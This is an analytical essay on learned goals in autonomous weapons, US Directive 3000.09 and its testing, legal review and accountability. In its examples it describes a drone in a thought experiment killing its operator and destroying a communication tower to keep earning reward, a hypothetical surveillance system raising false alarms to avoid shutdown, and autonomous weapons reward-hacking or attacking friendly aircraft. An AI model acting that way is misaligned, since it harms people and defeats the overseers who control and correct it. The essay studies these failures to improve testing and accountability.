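DARPA next put agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first dogfights in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a person. Breaking Defense reports that the X-62A had fail-safes and never broke human norms for safe flight. According to Johns Hopkins APL, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the AI-piloted aircraft on 2 May 2024.

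These flights are much better evidence of skill than simulator results, because real air and controls don't match a model exactly. They reveal less about an agent's goals, because the other aircraft in a dogfight test is still the opponent and the test can't show what the agent would do near a friendly aircraft.

The US Air Force is now buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Its publication *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* describes a plan to buy the software separately from the aircraft. Six companies hold contracts, and three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing in the first round. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027.

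In *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), a former F-16 pilot who works for Shield AI distinguishes two kinds of software. Platform autonomy keeps the jet stable and under control, while mission autonomy makes the tactical decisions. A learned goal would belong to mission autonomy.

That software is advancing quickly. In February 2026, Shield AI's program, Hivemind, made its first flight on Anduril's jet and handled changes to its mission in the air (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). By November, it had flown several of the jets in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). News came on 1 December that General Atomics' jet had launched a missile at a target that existed only as data (Stassis, 2026,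 *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

Neither the Air Force nor Bradley explains how any of this software got its tactics. Some programs may have learned them through reinforcement learning, while others may mostly follow rules written by programmers. Until the developers publish more, outsiders can't tell whether the software has learned goals that could misgeneralize.

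### An agent that has only met enemies

Suppose an air force trains an agent with a sensible reward. The agent earns 1 point for each second it holds a hostile aircraft in its gun cone and loses 10 for each second it holds a friendly one there. The agent also receives a friend signal for each aircraft, which is 1 if that aircraft answers an identification query and 0 otherwise. Every aircraft in training is hostile, so the penalty never applies and the signal is always 0.

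The constant zero affects what the network can learn. A weight is a number that sets how strongly an input influences the network, and the simplest training method adjusts it like this:

change in weight = learning rate × error × input

If the input is always 0 during training, its weight keeps the random value it started with. When the agent first meets a friendly jet, the input becomes 1 and that random weight starts to affect how the agent flies. The effect might be too small to notice, or it might disrupt the controls.

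Testers then run 100 simulated patrols, each with one hostile and one friendly jet. The friendly jet starts closer in 50 of them and the hostile jet in the other 50. The table shows two possible results.

| First firing position gained | Capability failure | Misgeneralized goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friendly jet closer: on the friendly jet | 9 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Friendly jet closer: on the hostile jet | 7 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
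| Hostile jet closer: on the hostile jet | 10 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Hostile jet closer: on the friendly jet | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

If the agent has a capability failure, the flight record shows the controls swinging back and forth whenever the friendly jet replies. The agent gains a firing position in only 34 of the 100 patrols and shows little preference for either aircraft.

An agent with a misgeneralized goal flies as smoothly as it did in training and gains a firing position in 98 patrols. Its first target is the nearest aircraft in 94 of them and the hostile aircraft in 51. The testers then give the agent 500 practice fights that include friendly jets, compared with 50,000 fights in its original training. If it then goes for the hostile jet in 95 of 100 new patrols, it already had the necessary information and skill before the extra practice.

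None of the inputs that Pope and colleagues describe for the AlphaDogfight agents marks an aircraft as friendly. Such an agent might attack a friendly jet as smoothly as an enemy one, but it would have no means of telling the two apart. Under Shah's condition, that attack would be a capability failure.

### When the reward is wrong

A bad reward can produce the same flight record as a misgeneralized goal. Suppose the engineers had awarded a point for each second with *any* aircraft in the cone, because they hadn't considered that a friendly one might be there. An agent trained on that reward would also fly smoothly into position behind the nearest jet.

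Investigators can distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward by running the original reward code on the recorded flight. If the agent held a friendly jet in its cone for three seconds, a sensible reward might give −30 points and a bad one +3. A negative score means that the agent learned something other than what its reward described, while a positive score means that the engineers rewarded the wrong behavior.

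Reward shaping complicates this check. The gun term might correctly penalise attacks on friendly aircraft while a carelessly written pointing term rewards aiming at the closest aircraft, friendly or not. Investigators should therefore score each term separately. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages unintended behaviour.

The right repair also depends on the reward. Adding friendly jets to the training should help if the reward is sensible, but with a bad reward it would give the agent more practice at attacking them.

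This distinction also explains what went wrong in a famous story about a military drone, although the events never happened. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, told a London conference about a drone learning in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator sometimes forbade an attack, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quotes Hamilton, so it killed the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using, according to PolitiFact.

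Hamilton soon said he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a correction from the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, describing the story as a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Vice reports that the Air Force never ran such a test, in simulation or otherwise. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

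The story describes a badly specified reward. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on four. An obedient drone earns 60 points, while one that kills the operator first can earn 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator would lower that plan's score to 50, but destroying the tower would still earn 100. At each stage, the drone does what earns the most points, in the same simulator where it is learning.

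In a story about goal misgeneralization, the drone would have to be rewarded only for approved attacks, and the operator would have to approve every attack during training. The drone could then learn to attack every missile site it found, and attack anyway the first time an operator refused.

Either version would also require a simulator that includes an operator the agent can attack, since otherwise the agent couldn't learn to kill its operator by trial and error. AlphaDogfight simulated only the two aircraft.

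### Scenarios that leave out the training

Colijn and Podar invent several failures of autonomous weapons and give each a technical label. In the clearest example, a system that must reduce enemy presence by minimising the sound of gunfire starts attacking construction sites and fireworks. They call this reward hacking, which is right, because silencing fireworks does reduce the measured noise.

Other labels that Colijn and Podar use depend on details they don't supply. In one scenario, a weapon that adapts during a war begins to attack bridges and power plants because it classifies them as important to the enemy. They call this specification gaming, meaning the weapon exploits a loophole in its rules. That fits if its reward counted damage to enemy supplies and ignored harm to civilians. But if the reward penalised attacks on civilian infrastructure, and training had included only military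 depots, the behaviour would be goal misgeneralization. They do label their convoy-tracking drone as goal misgeneralization, but they don't supply these details for it either.

They also imagine a unit ordered to "defend at all costs" that ignores a recall. Taken literally, the order allows this. A unit that had never received a recall in training might also fail to recognise one, which would be a capability failure.

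Their example of deceptive alignment is a surveillance system that passes its tests, then raises false alarms once deployed so that nobody will shut it down for underperforming. An ordinary detector could also pass tests on familiar terrain, then raise false alarms on unfamiliar terrain once deployed. To show deception, investigators would need evidence that the system distinguished testing from deployment and changed its behaviour for that reason.

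### No known accident

No publicly documented weapon accident is known to involve a goal learned by reinforcement learning.

On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A, part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that the company traced the accident to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. In Bradley's terms, this was a fault in platform autonomy. It was a capability failure and involved no choice of target.

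The lack of reported accidents is only weak evidence that learned goals are safe in weapons. Few agents trained by reinforcement learning, if any, have carried live weapons among friendly aircraft, and armed forces may keep some accidents secret. Stassis (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* that the US Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, so opportunities for accidents could grow quickly.

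## The US directive on autonomous weapons: what each failure asks of testing, repair and responsibility

Any armed jet that chooses its own targets for the US Air Force will have to meet rules that the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, prescribes how to test, review and approve autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban them, contrary to a number of news reports.

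Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. A last-mile drone that follows the truck its pilot picked is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for propane tanks, as the one in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did, is autonomous.

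The directive classes homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. Because the seeker will follow whatever matches its proxy, these procedures protect bystanders by keeping other matches out of its view.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and again before fielding. These officials must verify, among other things, that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

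The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised systems that strike objects rather than people to defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption appears to cover the Patriot, the type of weapon that killed three coalition airmen in 2003, though a Patriot battery would still need testing and a legal review. The directive doesn't cover mines, although they use some of the crudest proxies of any weapon.

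### One definition for both failures

The directive defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Possible causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

The words "intended or designed" make the definition cover proxy errors as well as malfunctions. The Patriot that destroyed the Tornado performed as designed but not as its users intended, so the Pentagon couldn't exclude such a case by arguing that the system worked. But the definition doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure, and the list of causes includes both. Jamming causes a capability failure by depriving the weapon of information, while a decoy causes a proxy error by presenting the features the weapon uses to identify targets, even though the weapon's capabilities are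 intact.

The list is not exhaustive and doesn't mention badly chosen target features or misleading training data, though "human error" or "unanticipated situations" could cover both. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the Pentagon carried the list over from the 2012 version, which may explain why it doesn't address learned proxies directly.

An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition depends only on the outcome, so both tractors from the opening example would qualify. It is useful for counting harm but doesn't help explain what caused it.

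The testing rules distinguish more clearly between the failures. Testers must verify that any AI in the weapon is robust according to its design requirements, which mainly tests capability. They must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include looking for learned proxies, although the directive doesn't specify what the analysis should involve.

Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data. The Pentagon wants evidence that it can correct faults quickly, but the same test could also help diagnose them. If brief retraining is enough to make a drone choose launchers over crane trucks, its sensors were already collecting the necessary information. Shah and colleagues use almost the same condition to distinguish goal misgeneralization from a lack of capability.

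### An overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The update was due by 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so it is unclear what will change.

The memorandum separates skills from objectives more clearly than the directive does. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. If the Pentagon tested for each separately, it would be more likely to notice a weapon that performs very well at the wrong task.

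However, steerability alone would not be enough. The crane-truck drone was quite steerable, since 200 new pictures corrected most of its errors. Its developers could have changed what it pursued, but they had not found out what it was pursuing. They needed to test the drone's choices in conditions where launchers and raised arms did not always appear together.

Outside the Pentagon, most suggestions concern the directive's scope. An article in Just Security argues for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The same tests could then apply to a bad proxy in a headquarters computer as to one in a drone.

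A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed rewrite could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026).

The Pentagon may already have trouble following its own guidance. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of military AI projects that lists automatic target recognition among the uses examined. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, without monitoring, the Pentagon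 could easily fail to notice when a weapon moves into surroundings full of objects that match its proxy.

A separate memo on counter-drone weapons, which Hegseth signed on 28 September, shows how faster approval can affect the two failures differently. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, once the armed services have reviewed a system's safety for a given use case, they may not review it again unless a significant change has made it riskier. If an interceptor's motor and fuse are unchanged, they will probably work as well as before. But suppose the interceptor uses "small, slow and flying" as its proxy for an attack drone, and the army moves it from a desert outpost to a base beside a model-aircraft club. The same interceptor is now much more likely to hit the wrong thing. The rule can address this risk only if reviewers treat the surroundings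 as part of the use case.

### Testing for the two failures

Testers can find a capability failure by making the conditions steadily harder, without a theory about what the weapon has learned. They add fog, increase the distance or change the viewing angle until the weapon no longer performs well enough, then prohibit its use beyond that point.

This method can miss a learned proxy, because the proxy may still coincide with the target under harder conditions. If every launcher on the range has its tubes raised and no other truck has a raised arm, a drone that seeks raised arms will appear to detect launchers well in any weather in which it can see. Testers have to separate the proxy from the target by showing the drone launchers with lowered tubes and crane trucks with raised arms. Shaya made a similar separation in radar images by blanking out the vehicles and leaving the background.

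A large number of ordinary tests is a poor substitute. Suppose the drone makes 300 passes over realistic scenes without a single wrong attack. A common rule of thumb gives an upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of passes = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

The limit applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. If a working crane truck appears in one scene in 1,000, the testers have about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of seeing none in 300 passes. On a building site, the same drone might still attack nine crane trucks out of ten, as it did in the clear-air trials.

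Parking a few crane trucks on the range would expose the fault in an afternoon, but only if testers think to try crane trucks. Testers can narrow the search by covering parts of each picture to see which parts change the label. They can also pay people to try to fool the weapon. DARPA did something similar when it let Marines try to sneak past a detection system.

The directive already calls for tests against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures. A team playing the enemy may well discover a proxy, but it will concentrate on tricks useful to an enemy. Bakers and crane drivers aren't trying to trick anyone, so testers also need plenty of ordinary civilian objects.

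### Better steering and more wrong hits

The usual repairs for a capability failure are a better camera, a faster computer, or more pictures taken in bad conditions. These repairs can make a weapon more dangerous if it identifies targets by a bad proxy. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann make the general argument about advanced AI in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They distinguish systems that act incompetently in unfamiliar situations from systems that competently pursue undesirable goals, and are more concerned about the competent ones.

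Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones to destroy military trucks. Their detector has learned to look for fabric covers, so it picks a military truck on 80% of flights and a farm lorry on the other 20%. The drones then hit whatever they picked half the time:

wrong hits = flights × chance of picking a wrong target × chance of hitting it = 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100

Engineers could improve the steering so that the drones hit 90% of what they pick. Or they could retrain the detector on pictures of covered farm lorries, so that it picks a lorry on only 2% of flights.

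| Repair | Military trucks hit | Farm lorries hit | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Better steering | 720 | 180 | 100 |
| Retrained detector | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Both | 882 | 18 | 100 |

Better steering raises the success rate in the army's statistics from 40% to 72% and cuts misses by four fifths, but the drones also destroy 80 more farm lorries.

This result depends on the army flying as many drones as before. If it stops after destroying 400 trucks, it now needs only about 556 drones, which will miss far less often but still hit about 100 lorries, the same number as before. Better steering leaves the ratio at one lorry for every four trucks, so it adds wrong hits only if the army uses it to attack more targets, as an army at war probably would.

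Misses can also kill people, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did when it struck an apartment building. If a share *m* of misses hit something civilian, and each of those counts the same as a hit on a farm lorry, the 1,000 flights cause 100 + 500*m* civilian hits with the old steering and 180 + 100*m* with the new. The totals are equal when *m* is 20%. Better steering therefore raises the total over open fields, where few misses hit anything, but could lower it over a crowded city despite the bad proxy.

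More training data can fail in a similar way. If the military trucks in the new pictures all have fabric covers too, and the pictures still include no covered farm lorries, training won't penalise the detector for using the cover as a proxy. The detector may just learn to spot fabric covers from farther away, which would put more farm lorries at risk of being targeted.

Retraining can also replace one bad proxy with another. After the repair, testers should check that the new detector ignores covered lorries and look for other objects that fool it. A written proxy is easier to repair because engineers can edit the rule and read the new version. The Tornado inquiry, for example, could recommend tighter criteria without first having to discover what the existing ones were.

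### What an enemy and an operator can see

Smoke and jamming exploit weak capabilities and usually make a weapon miss. An enemy gains more from a weapon that consistently pursues a proxy for its intended target, because the enemy can then control where it goes. Anyone who learned that a drone seeks raised arms rather than launchers could draw it away from a real launcher with a drainpipe bolted to an old lorry.

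Gallego fears a worse use of this control, in which adversaries manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing friendly troops or civilians so that host countries restrict American access to bases. An erratic drone would suit this plot poorly because nobody could predict its target. But if the drone had a known proxy, an enemy agent could attach the drainpipe to one of the host country's army trucks.

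Engineers can make decoys harder to build by requiring two unrelated features, such as a raised arm and the heat of recently fired tubes. The drone would then ignore the drainpipe, but it would also ignore every launcher that had not yet fired, which is the same trade-off as in Moyes's circles.

A human supervisor might catch either kind of error, but the warning signs differ. An operator watching live video from the crane-truck drone sees a box drawn around the object the drone is approaching. In fog, the box jumps from a truck to a shed and back, and even a tired operator may notice the problem and call off the attack. In clear air, the operator doesn't get this warning, because the box stays on the crane truck while the confidence figure rises.

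The directive requires weapons to give operators clear feedback on system status. In the clear-air attack, that feedback would be reassuring because the camera, link and steering would all be working, so a proxy error is harder to suspect. It is often easier to confirm, but the operator would need time to look at the picture itself. A person who looked could easily recognise the crane, whereas in fog the operator might know that the drone could not identify objects reliably but be unable to tell what was below it.

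One of the directive's automatic safeguards has a similar gap. If a weapon can't complete its engagement within the time and area that its users set, it must stop or request further input from the operator. This would stop a drone that had wandered off in the fog, but not one that promptly attacked a crane truck in the middle of the permitted area.

Supervision will matter more if people start fewer attacks themselves. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If practice moves toward the doctrine, operators will depend heavily on warning signs, but a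 drone that pursues the wrong truck with high confidence gives very few of them.

### Legal review before use

Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the directive requires a legal review whenever the military acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

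One of the main questions in such a review is whether the weapon is indiscriminate. The law prohibits attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective and that is therefore liable to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. The crane-truck drone attacked every kind of truck at a similar rate in fog, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that nobody can aim it in those conditions.

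In clear air, how well the drone discriminates depends on its surroundings. It attacked cranes with raised arms almost as often as launchers with raised tubes, so it would be nearly useless at telling them apart on a building site. In a desert with no cranes, the same drone would discriminate very well. An army could easily use it indiscriminately, though it probably isn't indiscriminate by nature.

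A reviewer might therefore approve the drone but prohibit flying it in fog or near building sites. The fog restriction follows from ordinary performance tests, but the reviewer could write the building-site restriction only if somebody had already discovered the proxy.

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved. Retraining can change millions of the network's parameters without changing the program code or the list of targets, so the weapon may have a different proxy even if its documentation looks the same. Reviewers would do better to compare what the old and new versions attack in the same link-breaking tests.

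A short deadline may also affect the review. The September memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. A lawyer can read a written rule in much less time, but nobody can read a learned proxy that way, so the deadline is workable only if the required information includes the results of tests designed to find such a proxy.

An international agreement could require such tests, but the latest attempt to start negotiating binding rules failed. States met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They agreed only to continue work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia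 blocked formal negotiations.

Government experts had agreed beforehand on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be binding. The ICRC warned that autonomous weapons make it harder to comply with the law because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. An undiscovered proxy is one source of that difficulty. Existing law still applies, but for now each government decides how thoroughly its reviewers must check what a weapon has learned.

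### Whether anyone could have foreseen the error

After a wrong strike, responsibility depends heavily on what people knew beforehand. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, so an honest mistake may be lawful if they took reasonable care. The threshold for criminal liability is higher. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

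A known proxy makes a particular error foreseeable. If the manual warns that the drone attacks raised arms, a commander who sends it over a building site can't plausibly claim surprise when it hits a crane. Known limits on capability also make errors foreseeable, so a commander who launches the drone in fog despite a warning has taken a foreseeable risk too.

Engineers, at least, can usually foresee problems with a written proxy from the start, because the rule exists before the weapon does. Officials can still fail to pass that knowledge on, as they did with Patriot before the loss of the Tornado. In such a case, the people who knew about the problem and kept the weapon in service unchanged seem more responsible than a crew with one minute to decide.

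A mistake caused by a learned proxy can be blameless the first time and reckless when it is repeated. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the first drone strike on a crane truck, but once investigators have published their results, every commander who receives them knows about the danger. An army could keep its commanders ignorant by not investigating, and it would be perverse for the law to reward this.

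Developers may not be able to claim ignorance for long either. Researchers have warned since 2004 that radar recognition software can rely on the background, and Shaya's code for testing this is public. A company that sells target recognition software without running a similar test has arguably failed to take reasonable care, even if it did not know which proxy its software had learned. Criminal law might not cover that failure, but procurement contracts and weapons reviews could.

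Only a person or an institution can plausibly be blamed for these errors. Under the June memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable at every level of command. The directive's approval process leaves a record of which officials approved a weapon and what they were supposed to verify. When a learned proxy leads to a strike, this record may be the best available evidence of who is responsible, because no engineer wrote the rule the weapon followed.

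### Whether the difference matters to the victims

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think the distinction matters little. The tractor's driver is dead whether haze or a bad proxy caused the strike. In both cases, the attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement doesn't depend on the cause either.

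The sceptic is right about victims, because a family's compensation shouldn't depend on a technical diagnosis, especially since the explosion has usually destroyed the evidence. Governments should also report mistaken strikes without waiting for a diagnosis. Otherwise, an army could withhold the news for years while its engineers disagreed about the training data.

But the same duty can require different actions. Waiting for the haze to clear makes sense for a drone that can't see well. Clear weather makes the track-seeking drone more likely to strike a tractor, so the useful precaution is to keep it away from farms. An army that treats every wrong strike as a malfunction will tend to buy better sensors and steering, because those fix malfunctions. As the farm-lorry example shows, it could then report fewer misses every year while destroying more lorries.
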